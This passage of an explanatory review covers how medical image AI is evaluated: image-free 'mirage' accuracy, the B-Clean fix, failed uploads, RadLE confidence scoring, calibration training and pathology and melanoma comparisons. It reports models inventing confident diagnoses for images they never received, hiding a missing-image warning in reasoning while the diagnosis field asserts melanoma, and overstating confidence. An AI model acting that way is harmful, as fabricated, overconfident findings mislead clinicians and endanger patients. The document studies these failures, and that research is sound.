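| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |

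Gemini 3 Pro's scores don't fit one of the study's main claims, that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than it gained from the images. On MicroVQA, the model scored 32.1% without images and 36.7 points higher with them. These figures come from a later part of the study and may reflect separate runs, but the claim looks too strong for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the three models.

The mirage score also doesn't correct for lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, another of the six sets, has yes/no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them, its mirage score would still be 71%. MicroVQA has five options, so chance is 20%. Subtracting that from both of GPT-5.1's results gives 23.8 / 41.5, or 57%. GPT-5.1 therefore kept more than half of its above-chance accuracy without the images, which is still a serious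 problem for a test of visual skill.

Some of this accuracy probably comes from exposure to the questions during training. Naming the question set in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that its training data included the set or similar material.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues went further by fine-tuning a text-only language model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice dataset about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier chatbot they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the missing X-rays.

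The model must have learned from the wording of the questions and options which answers tend to be correct, since it can't have learned to read X-rays. The held-out questions shared the same patterns of wording. The radiologists had no practice with these patterns, so their lower score is weak evidence about their skill.

The result is a particular problem for specialised models, because their developers often fine-tune on the training portion of a public question set and report accuracy on the test portion. Such a model may have learned about X-rays, the question set, or both, and its accuracy doesn't show which. Zafar, Murali and Vashist, in *Beyond Accuracy*, cite recent work in which training on text alone matched or beat training with images on medical question sets. Developers should therefore also report the model's score without images. This problem affects the reader studies of AIRead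 and Harrison.Rad much less, because radiologists compared free-text reports with the films.

### Guessing and the B-Clean repair

Test designers commonly look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with leaving the image out without saying so, which meant the model could assume an image was present. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three question sets when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic set, it did better in 23 of 30 subjects when the missing image wasn't mentioned, and worse in five.

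They argue that a model told to guess answers cautiously from the clues in the question, while a model that responds as if an image were present invents one that fits, drawing on associations from its training that it would not otherwise use. This is plausible, but they tested only one model. The extra instruction also required a reason for the answer and conflicted with an earlier instruction to answer from the image, and either of these could have lowered the score.

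Whatever the cause, asking models to guess misses some of the questions they can answer without an image. B-Clean, the repair that Asadi and colleagues propose, therefore leaves the images out without comment:

1. Run every model under comparison on the whole question set without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Run all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

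This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. With images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on those 240, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 68.8% to 23.2%.

These drops make the models seem to see less than they do. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean deletes many sound questions because of lucky guesses. The remaining questions are also unusually hard, since their wording led all three models to a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from chance. Asadi and colleagues caution that the cleaned scores are only valid for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

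Even the changes in ranking were small. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three sets, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on two of them, by margins of one or two points. Asadi and colleagues recommend private test sets, such as the RadLE collection of difficult radiology cases, because public questions eventually end up in training data.

### Do models use the images they receive?

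Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, welcomed the Stanford study as support for earlier findings that these models see poorly. Asadi and colleagues are more careful and say they don't claim that models never use images. A model that invents an X-ray when none is supplied may still read a real one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that researchers can't tell from the output alone whether an answer about a real image came from the image, so they have to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

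In *MedVIGIL*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without images on 300 questions that radiologists had screened to make sure they needed the image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.9% correctly with the images and 9.1% without them, a mirage score of only 14%. Part of the drop probably came from the model appropriately objecting or declining to answer, because one of the five options allowed this and 9.1% is well below chance. But accuracy on these questions also fell when Jiang and colleagues gradually blurred the images, while accuracy on questions answerable from text stayed flat, which shows that the models were using the images. The 14% mirage score is far below the 70% to 80% average, which suggests that such scores depend as much on the questions as on the model.

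Replacing the image is a harder test than removing it, because there is no missing image for the model to detect. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) swapped each image for the most similar one available and tested four systems with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 48 to 61 points on general question sets but by no more than 6.5 points on medical ones. The small drop on medical sets may not mean that the systems ignored the images, because two chest films that look alike often share the same findings, and the original answer may still have been correct after many of the swaps.

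### Newer chatbots

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) repeated the false-attachment prompt on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and added a sentence about the patient's age, race and sex. It ran each combination of model and patient description 100 times for each of three missing images (a chest X-ray, a brain MRI and an image of a skin mole), giving 11,700 responses.

The three chatbots differed widely in how often they invented diagnoses. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined, and invented diagnoses in at most about 6% of runs. GPT-5.4 invented some diagnoses for every combination of patient details. On chest X-rays, it did so in 11% of runs when the prompt gave no patient details and in 77% when the prompt described a 32-year-old Black man. All 77 diagnoses for him were sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. For a white man of the same age, its most common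 diagnosis was a pneumothorax.

Claude Opus 4.7 declined every time for 30 of the 36 combinations of patient and image. But when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. Changing "mole" to "lesion" cut this to zero, so a developer who tested only "lesion" would have concluded that the model was safe.

Melanoma is more common in older white people, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. Vohra notes that the experiment can't show whether the chatbots' answers reflect realistic estimates of prevalence or bias, though neither justifies a diagnosis without an image. It is also unclear how much the chatbots have improved since the Stanford study. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Gemini 3 Pro had on a similar prompt, but Vohra's response form let the model leave the diagnosis blank, which makes declining easier.

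### The same test on specialised models

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested LLaVA-Rad, which writes radiology findings, and the smaller MedGemma with yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They asked each question in several wordings, then removed the image. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, 98.5% of LLaVA-Rad's answers stayed the same both across all the wordings and without the image. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the answer to the original wording stayed the same without the image.

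| Model | Unchanged, MIMIC-CXR | Unchanged, PadChest | Correct with film, PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 79.5% | 99.3% | 82.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned for consistency | 67.9% | 64.9% | 61.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 55.1% | 42.9% | 42.3% |
| MedGemma-4B, fully fine-tuned for consistency | 80.6% | 78.5% | 41.5% |

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the film. About half of the MIMIC-CXR questions have the answer yes, so a model that read every film perfectly and said yes whenever the film was missing would give the same answer about half the time. MedGemma gave the same answer 55.1% of the time, which is close to that, but LLaVA-Rad did so 79.5% of the time. On PadChest, where 81% of the answers are yes, LLaVA-Rad was about as accurate as if it had always said yes.

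A model can also depend on the film and still misread it. The counts imply that MedGemma would have been right on about 98% of the PadChest questions without the film and 42% with it. A yes/no question shouldn't reveal what a particular film shows, so either the wording reveals most of the answers or the labels are faulty. The MIMIC-CXR results are more trustworthy, although they cover fewer than 100 questions per model.

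Sadanandan and Behzadan warn that training a model to answer consistently can teach it to ignore the image. Their warning fits MedGemma, but the same kind of training made LLaVA-Rad's answers depend more on the image.

MedGemma's behaviour also varies with the type of image. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) selected images that MedGemma had classified correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps until each image was completely black. Given a black image, it declined to answer any of the 256 questions about the retina but diagnosed actinic keratosis, a rough patch from sun damage, in all 346 questions about skin. On the radiology questions in VQA-RAD, 25% to 29% of its answers stayed correct at every step, and nearly all of those answers were "no".

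Even MedGemma's caution about the retina depended on where the option to decline appeared in the list. The option originally came last, and when Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or the middle, the model stopped declining altogether. A developer who tested only the original order would have wrongly concluded that the model could recognise a useless image.

Jiang and colleagues included a medical model, HuatuoGPT-Vision, in their image-removal test. It scored 20.6% without images, the highest of the four models compared, and they suggest that medical fine-tuning had mainly improved its knowledge of text. But random guessing among five options would score about the same, so the model may have declined to answer less often than the chatbots did. None of these experiments included the best report-writing models, AIRead and Harrison.Rad, so it is unknown how they respond to a missing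 or black film.

### When an upload fails

Missing images are a practical hazard because software can lose them without alerting anyone. An upload may fail, a hospital system may send a patient's record without the scan, or one AI agent may pass only a text summary to another. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, reports that OpenAI's older o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time in the company's own tests.

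In 62 of its 94 melanoma diagnoses for Vohra, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still named the disease in the separate diagnosis field. If a hospital program copied only that field into a patient's record, the warning would be lost, and even a careful reader might miss the error.

Developers are trying several remedies. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains models to refuse blank and mismatched images. In *MARCUS* (2026), O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues built a specialised system for heart tests. A supervising program compares each component's answers with those it gives when the question is reworded or the image is removed. Asadi and colleagues report that the components produced mirages about as often as frontier chatbots, but that this check reduced the whole system's rate to zero without lowering its diagnostic accuracy.

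Ordinary software can catch the simplest failures by confirming that a file has arrived and that its pixels aren't all identical. Mismatched images are harder to catch. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), the general model InternVL3-38B was asked which structure a large mass arose from. It answered "the pituitary gland" for both a blank image and an unrelated photograph, and a separate detector blocked both answers. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) found in *MedObvious* that 17 models were unreliable at checking whether an image was suitable to read. A chest film from the wrong patient would probably pass all these checks, so the hospital's software still has to match the image to the patient before the model receives it.

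## Difficult diagnoses and stated confidence

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), the private test set that Asadi and colleagues recommend, measures how well a model can name the disease in images that radiologists chose for their difficulty. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India runs it. The first version scored only the diagnosis. In the second, the model also reports its confidence and can decline to answer.

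### The first version

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 50 cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Two radiologists selected the cases from submissions by colleagues at several institutions. Each case had to have one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the images alone. The models were prompted to give only the single most specific diagnosis, with no description or expression of uncertainty. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

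In September 2025, four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), and four trainees averaged 45%. The best chatbot, GPT-5, scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 51% through Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025).

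The claim in that title is doubtful, because the trainees' reported overall score of 45% is impossible if they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, those three scores average 56%, which would put the trainees ahead of Gemini's web score and level with its average over the three runs. Even if 45% is right, Gemini's six-point lead amounts to three cases.

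The improvement over GPT-5 is much larger, at more than ten cases, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain it because the cases are private. Memorisation is harder to rule out with public questions. Mercor, a data vendor, tested five newer chatbots on its own extension of MedXpertQA-MM, one of the public sets in the Stanford mirage study. The chatbots scored 12 to 21 points lower than on the original questions, although the new questions may also be harder.

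Giving GPT-5 more time to reason hardly helped. Its score rose from 25% at the lowest effort to 26% at the highest, while its average response time rose from about 10 seconds to 66. This is probably because further reasoning can't recover a finding that the model failed to detect. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar pattern outside medicine. They gave 18 models tasks that people find easy, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

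### Six kinds of visual reasoning error

Datta and colleagues also read the reasoning text that chatbots display before an answer. They sorted the errors into six classes and illustrated each with a case that GPT-5 got wrong.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | Missing a visible abnormality | Missed a ureterocele, a swelling of the tube that carries urine from the kidney, where it enters the bladder |
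| Over-detection | Reporting an abnormality that isn't there | Reported cysts in both kidneys of the same patient, whose kidneys looked normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Mislocalisation | Putting a real abnormality in the wrong place | Found a cyst in the centre of the chest but not that it was inside the heart |
| Misinterpretation | Giving a real finding the wrong explanation | Noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder, when the collarbone had separated from the shoulder blade |
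| Premature closure | Settling on a diagnosis too early | Diagnosed nerve damage in the brainstem in a patient with Joubert syndrome, an inherited brain malformation |
| Findings-summary discordance | Reaching a conclusion that contradicts the findings | Described over-inflated lungs, then called the chest X-ray normal |

They describe four biases that may contribute to these errors. In a patient with an incompletely formed thighbone, GPT-5 noted signs of the right diagnosis but went back to its first idea, a hip that had developed abnormally. It tended to diagnose rare chest conditions as common emergencies such as pneumonia. In a patient with cirrhosis, it focused on a meaningless dark patch in the spleen and overlooked the shrunken liver. Finally, it identified two abnormal connections between the bones of a foot but reported only one, probably because the prompt required a single diagnosis.

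Datta and colleagues say that missed findings were common but don't publish a count for each class. They also caution that the biases are patterns in the text, not established mechanisms. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The reasoning can still contain plain errors. Five chatbots each gave a different wrong diagnosis for a CT scan showing a Spigelian hernia, in which tissue pushes through a weak spot in the side of the abdominal wall. GPT-5's reasoning included earlier bowel problems, such as Crohn's disease, although the prompt contained no medical history. OpenAI's o3 rated cancer as "more likely on a diagnostic quiz" than a harmless cyst for a dark area in a kidney. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had "concluded with certainty" that the problem was dying fatty tissue. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that the bowel was blocked, after noting that it couldn't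 determine the cause from one image. Its final answer left out that caveat because the prompt banned statements of uncertainty.

### RadLE 2.0 and "I don't know"

The 2026 version compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, and a wrong one loses the same number. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

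An invented example illustrates how much abstention, or declining to answer, can matter. Suppose that two models state full confidence in every answer they give, so that each case is worth 10 points won or lost:

- Model A answers all 200 cases and gets 60% right. It scores 120 × 10 − 80 × 10 = 400.
- Model B gets 50% right and 10% wrong, and abstains on the rest. It scores 100 × 10 − 20 × 10 = 800.

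Model A diagnoses 20 more patients correctly than Model B but also makes 60 more confident errors. Whether Model B should score twice as much depends on how much harm an error would do. With equal gains and losses, the expected score for answering at full confidence is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of being right, so answering raises the expected score whenever *p* is above 50%. If a wrong diagnosis lost three times as many points as a right one gained, the threshold would be 75%. Model A's total would then fall to −1,200 and Model B's to 400.

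A reader who answered every case at full confidence would need to get about 75% right to score 988.7, and about 69% right to score 758. The radiologists' score of about half the maximum therefore doesn't mean they were right half the time.

Different models did best on other measures. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy and came close to the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to pass to a person. That ability may matter more than a few points of accuracy to a hospital that wants a model to handle some cases alone and refer the rest.

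Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained specifically for medicine did much worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The CRASH Lab's researchers say several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less often.

Training on medical data may be partly responsible for models' unreliable confidence. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on radiology data raised accuracy but often made confidence less reliable. But the poor results may not extend to the best report-writing models. In Mall and colleagues' mock radiology examination, Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored far above the chatbots, though only on X-rays.

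### Calibration

Calibration is how well stated confidence matches how often a model is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 diagnoses with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 45 of 100 right at 50% confidence. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.05, so the error is 0.175.

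People are often badly calibrated too. Gueta (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, reports on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in Israel. On difficult X-rays, the participating professionals were right about 37% of the time but remained about 80% confident.

Byun and colleagues tested eight open general-purpose models on questions about medical images, and all eight were overconfident. The researchers estimated confidence from how often a model repeated its answer over 20 attempts, so the overconfident models were often repeating the same wrong answer. The largest version of Qwen3-VL answered 65.1% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 95.4%. The smallest version was less accurate and less confident, but the gap was also about 30 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

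Platt scaling, a simple correction, worked much better. Researchers use cases with known answers to fit a curve that converts a model's confidence into a more realistic figure, such as 65% instead of 95%. On open-ended questions, this cut the calibration error of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042.

The correction doesn't change how a model's answers rank by confidence, so a model that was more confident in a wrong diagnosis than in a right one still is. Byun and colleagues therefore added a check on whether the answer depends on the image. With this check, the probability that a correct answer would receive higher confidence than an incorrect one rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the models.

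A low calibration error can be misleading. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a doctor decide which answers to check. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that, with some existing methods, the confidence of two models, MedGemma and Qwen2-VL, clustered near their overall accuracy whether individual answers were right or wrong. After a different kind of calibration training, MedGemma offered a recommendation on about 74% of cases in an easier question set, and nearly all of those recommendations were correct. It abstained more often on a harder set, without a separate rule for when to do so.

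### Training a model to rate its own reports

In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) introduce ConRad, a method for training a model to rate its confidence in its reports as it writes them. They applied it to the smaller MedGemma, using chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. In one version the model rates its confidence in the whole report from 0 to 10, and in another it rates each sentence.

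During training, a program compares each report with the radiologist's and calculates its GREEN score, which runs from 0 to 1. If the GREEN score is *s* and the model's confidence, converted to the same scale, is *p*, the reward is proportional to:

*s* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *s*) × ln(1 − *p*)

The reward is highest when the stated confidence, *p*, equals the report's GREEN score, *s*. For a report with a GREEN score of 0.3, stating a confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of −1.64, while stating 0.3 gives −0.61. The model generates several outputs for the same film, and the training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The training changes only how the model chooses its confidence rating, so the reports don't improve.

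This formula encourages honest intermediate ratings, but a points system like RadLE 2.0's may not. If a lower rating shrinks the possible gain and loss in proportion, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 2 points at full confidence but only 1 at half confidence, so it would score best by overstating its confidence.

| Measure | MedGemma before ConRad | After ConRad |
|---|---|---|
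| Calibration error, whole reports | 0.642 | 0.106 |
| Correlation between confidence and GREEN score | 0.136 | 0.431 |
| Calibration error, sentences | 0.438 | 0.239 |
| Sentences rated 10 out of 10 | 1,379 | 53 |
| Share of those that the radiologist's report supported | 44.7% | 64.2% |

For whole reports, the rise in correlation is better evidence than the large fall in calibration error that ConRad taught the model to tell good reports from bad ones, though a correlation of 0.431 is still moderate. The reports had an average GREEN score of only about 0.25, so a model that rated every report at 0.25 would have had almost no calibration error without separating good reports from bad ones. Calibration also improved on the Indiana collection, which the training hadn't included.

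The ratings for single sentences were less reliable. After training, more than a third of the sentences with the highest possible rating still lacked support in the radiologist's report, though some may have been real findings that the report omitted. Deleting every sentence rated below 10 also removed many correct findings and cut the average GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore recommend highlighting doubtful sentences for a radiologist to check.

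Three clinicians also judged 50 reports. The correlation between the model's confidence and their ratings rose from 0.069 to 0.268, so confidence was still a weak guide to what the clinicians would accept. Asking MedGemma to rate its confidence also made its reports slightly worse, lowering its average GREEN score from 0.283 to 0.257 even before training. A separate small network that estimated quality from MedGemma's internal calculations avoided this drop and was almost as well calibrated as ConRad, with an error of 0.121. Outside researchers can't build such a network for a commercial chatbot, because the companies don't give access to those calculations.

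### What diagnosis tests leave out

Naming a disease is a different task from describing an image. A chatbot could name the main disease correctly on RadLE and still miss a nodule elsewhere on the scan. It could also describe a raised collarbone accurately but lose the point for naming the wrong injury. Some good reports don't name a disease. In the invented case of the 68-year-old, the radiologist called the nodule indeterminate and advised a CT scan. RadLE's first version would have excluded that case because the image alone isn't enough to make the diagnosis.

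A 2026 study in *Radiology* more directly separated a model's ability to read images from its ability to diagnose. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, the researchers used 100 chest imaging cases to study how models' advice influences people interpreting the images. Replacing the images with experts' written descriptions raised the model's diagnostic accuracy from 27% to 76%. The model therefore had enough medical knowledge to diagnose many of the cases when given a description. Some of the gain may have come from the experts' wording, since a radiologist who suspects a disease tends to mention the features that point to it.

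Datta and colleagues chose images that distinguish experts from novices, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that a chatbot would misread 70% of a hospital's scans. A high score wouldn't prove that it was safe for routine work either. Every case in the first version of the test had a disease to find, so it couldn't measure how often a model reports disease on a normal film.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, used 32 even more demanding cases. Most are orthopaedic, and each contains a feature that clinicians expected to mislead a model. Each of the seven AI systems tested passed between five and eight cases. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed five, and Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed seven each. The wrong answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty. But many of the questions asked for a treatment plan, so a failure doesn't always mean the system misread the image.

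All seven systems failed 11 of the cases. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice questions, most systems picked the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a second chatbot is rarely an independent check on the first. However, they had taken several of the wrong options from the systems' own free-text answers, which made such agreement more likely. A hip X-ray is better evidence for their conclusion, because all seven systems missed the same second fracture.

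Six of the clinical scenarios appeared twice, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open-ended one. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the question format, but chatbots can also give different answers to the same question. On RadLE, Gemini 3 Pro's total ranged from 26 to 30 out of 50 across three runs with the same prompt.

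## Pathology, skin, eye, CT and MRI images

A chest X-ray is usually one or two pictures, so a model can take in the whole examination at once. A CT or MRI study has hundreds of slices, and a pathology slide, a microscope scan of thin, stained tissue, can contain billions of pixels. Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, explain that GPT-5 shrinks any picture larger than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and accepts at most 50 pictures per request. One request can therefore cover only about 5% of a billion-pixel slide at full detail, so researchers usually show a chatbot a few chosen frames.

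Whoever chooses those frames has already done part of the diagnosis. If a 300-slice CT scan shows a small lung nodule on six slices, a radiologist has to spot it while scrolling through all 300. A chatbot that receives one of the six doesn't have to search, can't invent findings on the other 299, and may infer from the choice of slice that something is wrong. Seeing only chosen frames can also make the task harder, because a blood vessel in cross-section looks much like a nodule until the neighbouring slices show it continuing. A score on chosen frames therefore doesn't show how well the model would do with the whole study.

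Most comparisons outside plain X-rays also test a diagnosis or a yes/no answer instead of a written description. For example, Cao and Peng's trick questions covered five kinds of image but tested how well models resist faulty questions.

### PathChat against the chatbots

*A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes PathChat, a specialised pathology model from Harvard researchers. It combines an image encoder, trained on more than 100 million pieces of slides, with a 13-billion-parameter language model, and was trained on about 457,000 pathology instructions with answers. The researchers compared it with GPT-4V on 52 public cases. For each case, a pathologist selected the region of the slide relevant to the diagnosis, and the models chose a diagnosis from ten options.

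PathChat answered 78.8% of the 52 questions correctly and GPT-4V 25%. But GPT-4V declined to answer 24 of them, even after up to three attempts, and Lu and colleagues counted each refusal as wrong. On the 28 questions GPT-4V answered, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 79% for PathChat. When the models also received details such as the patient's age and history, the scores on all 52 cases rose to 90.5% for PathChat and 63.5% for GPT-4V.

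LLaVA-Med, the broad medical model trained on journal captions, scored about 14% from the image alone on the full set of 105 cases, compared with about 26% for the general LLaVA 1.5. Guessing would give 10%. As with chest X-rays, both the best and the worst models in the comparison were specialised.

PathChat's lead narrowed in a larger test with newer models. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) tested PathChat+, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 cases from six countries, covering 130 diagnoses. The reference answers are private. PathChat+ was best at naming the disease in its own words. On the multiple-choice questions written for each case, the three models scored between 74.3% and 77.7%, with no significant difference, and Gemini did best on the open questions written for each case.

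The scoring makes both free-text results less reliable, though not the multiple-choice result. Like the older metrics for X-ray reports, it measured how closely the text resembled the reference, so it could miss the difference between "leiomyoma", a harmless growth, and "leiomyosarcoma", a cancer. It could also favour short answers, and Gemini's median answer to the open questions was 39 characters long, against 81 for PathChat+.

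The models' mistakes about cancer are more informative than their ranks:

| Model | Benign growths called malignant | Malignant growths called benign |
|---|---|---|
| PathChat+ | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 | 10.7% | 33.5% |

GPT-5 classified a third of the cancers as benign. PathChat+ never used the two intermediate categories, "uncertain" and "in situ" (abnormal cells that haven't yet invaded nearby tissue), so it misclassified all ten cases that belonged in them. Pathologists who were unsure tended to choose one of those categories, which is a safer error because it prompts further tests.

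On 115 of the cases, each read by a specialist in the relevant field, PathChat+ did not differ significantly from the specialists on four of six tasks. The same was true of Gemini on two tasks and GPT-5 on one. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The setup also favoured the models, because Lems and colleagues included only cases whose diagnosis was clear from standard stains, and a pathologist who knew the answer selected up to four regions for each question. Three of PathChat's developers co-wrote the study.

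The chatbots answered the questions on each case in sequence, as a pathologist might ask them, and early mistakes sometimes led to later ones. After misdiagnosing an actinic keratosis, both chatbots rejected a later question about it as inapplicable. Both were more accurate on the multiple-choice questions when given each question separately.

### A better view of the slide

PathChat's results depend on a person choosing which regions of a slide it sees. To test chatbots on whole slides, researchers have commonly cut out random squares of 224 by 224 pixels at 20× magnification, shown each to a separate copy of the chatbot and taken a majority vote. Each copy therefore sees only one square of tissue, roughly a tenth of a millimetre across. Chatbots do badly on this test, and researchers have often concluded that pathology needs specialised models.

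Weihrauch and colleagues suspected that the set-up was the problem, so they tested GPT-5 with 72 combinations of square size, magnification, number of squares and voting method. A good all-round choice was 20 squares of 896 by 896 pixels at 10×, all sent in one request. Each square shows an area of tissue eight times as wide as one of the old squares did, so 20 of them cover about 43 times as much tissue as 30 of the old ones.

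The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four sets of questions about whole slides. SlideBench and ExpertVQA contain mixed questions about what a slide shows.

| Model and input | Cancer type | Organ | SlideBench | ExpertVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 30 small squares, majority vote | 15.1 | 38.1 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5, choosing its own regions | 32.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5, 20 large squares together | 39.5 | 62.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 |
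| SlideChat (specialised) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 70.5 | 37.5 |
| MedGemma 1.5 (broad medical) | 6.2 | 24.3 | 31.7 | 35.9 |
| PathAgent (specialised) | 9.3 | 38.9 | 49.5 | 44.5 |

With the best settings for each task and no changes to the model itself, GPT-5 reached 43.9% on cancer type and 71.6% on organ. A specialised model still led on only one set, SlideBench, which came from SlideChat's developers.

The second row comes from *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-5 selected the regions to zoom in on. This worked much better than the small squares, but large squares picked at random did at least as well. The amount of tissue GPT-5 is shown therefore seems to matter more than its ability to find the important part of a slide.

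Weihrauch and colleagues chose the settings using the same questions they report results on, which inflates those results. On 185 new slides covering 12 types of cancer, they compared small and large squares again, this time with all the squares in one request. Changing their size raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 32.7% to 36.5%, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 32.5% to 55.9%. Nobody tuned the input for the specialised models as carefully, and PathChat+ wasn't in the comparison. Grading prostate cancer, which depends on fine detail, remained hard for every model, and even GPT-5's best settings gave only 31.0%.

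Nobody has yet fairly tested the best pathology model against a current chatbot on whole slides. The evidence suggests that PathChat+ is better than chatbots at naming a disease in regions a pathologist has chosen, and that chatbots are better than the weaker specialised models when nobody has chosen the regions.

### Suspected melanoma

Photographs of skin avoid the problem of scale because the whole mole fits in one picture, but someone has still chosen which mole to photograph. *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi* tested ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 807 images of melanomas and ordinary moles. The images included both normal photographs and dermoscopic ones, which doctors take through a magnifying lens with special lighting.

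| Model | Sensitivity / specificity, normal photographs | Sensitivity / specificity, dermoscopic images |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 90.6% / 79.4% | 96.5% / 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% / 90.6% | 56.4% / 98.8% |

On normal photographs, both chatbots had a Youden's index of 70, so they were equally good at telling melanomas from harmless moles and differed only in how readily they reported melanoma. That difference was much larger on dermoscopic images. Among 1,000 moles of which 20 were melanomas, ChatGPT-4o's rates on these images would give about 19 melanomas found and 454 false alarms, enough to overwhelm a clinic. Gemini's would give 11 found and 12 false alarms, and nine people would go home with an untreated cancer.

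These tendencies are the reverse of those in *DALPHIN*, where Gemini over-reported cancer and GPT-5 missed it. The chatbot versions differed, as did the images, but a hospital can't assume that a chatbot cautious in one field will be cautious in another.

The melanoma study had no specialised model for comparison. *GPT Fusion* (Frederickson, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that chatbots remain less accurate at diagnosing melanoma than specialised convolutional neural networks, an older type of image classifier, so it tests a system in which ChatGPT combines the predictions of several such networks. But these networks output a label or a probability, so their higher accuracy doesn't show that a specialised model would describe a mole better.

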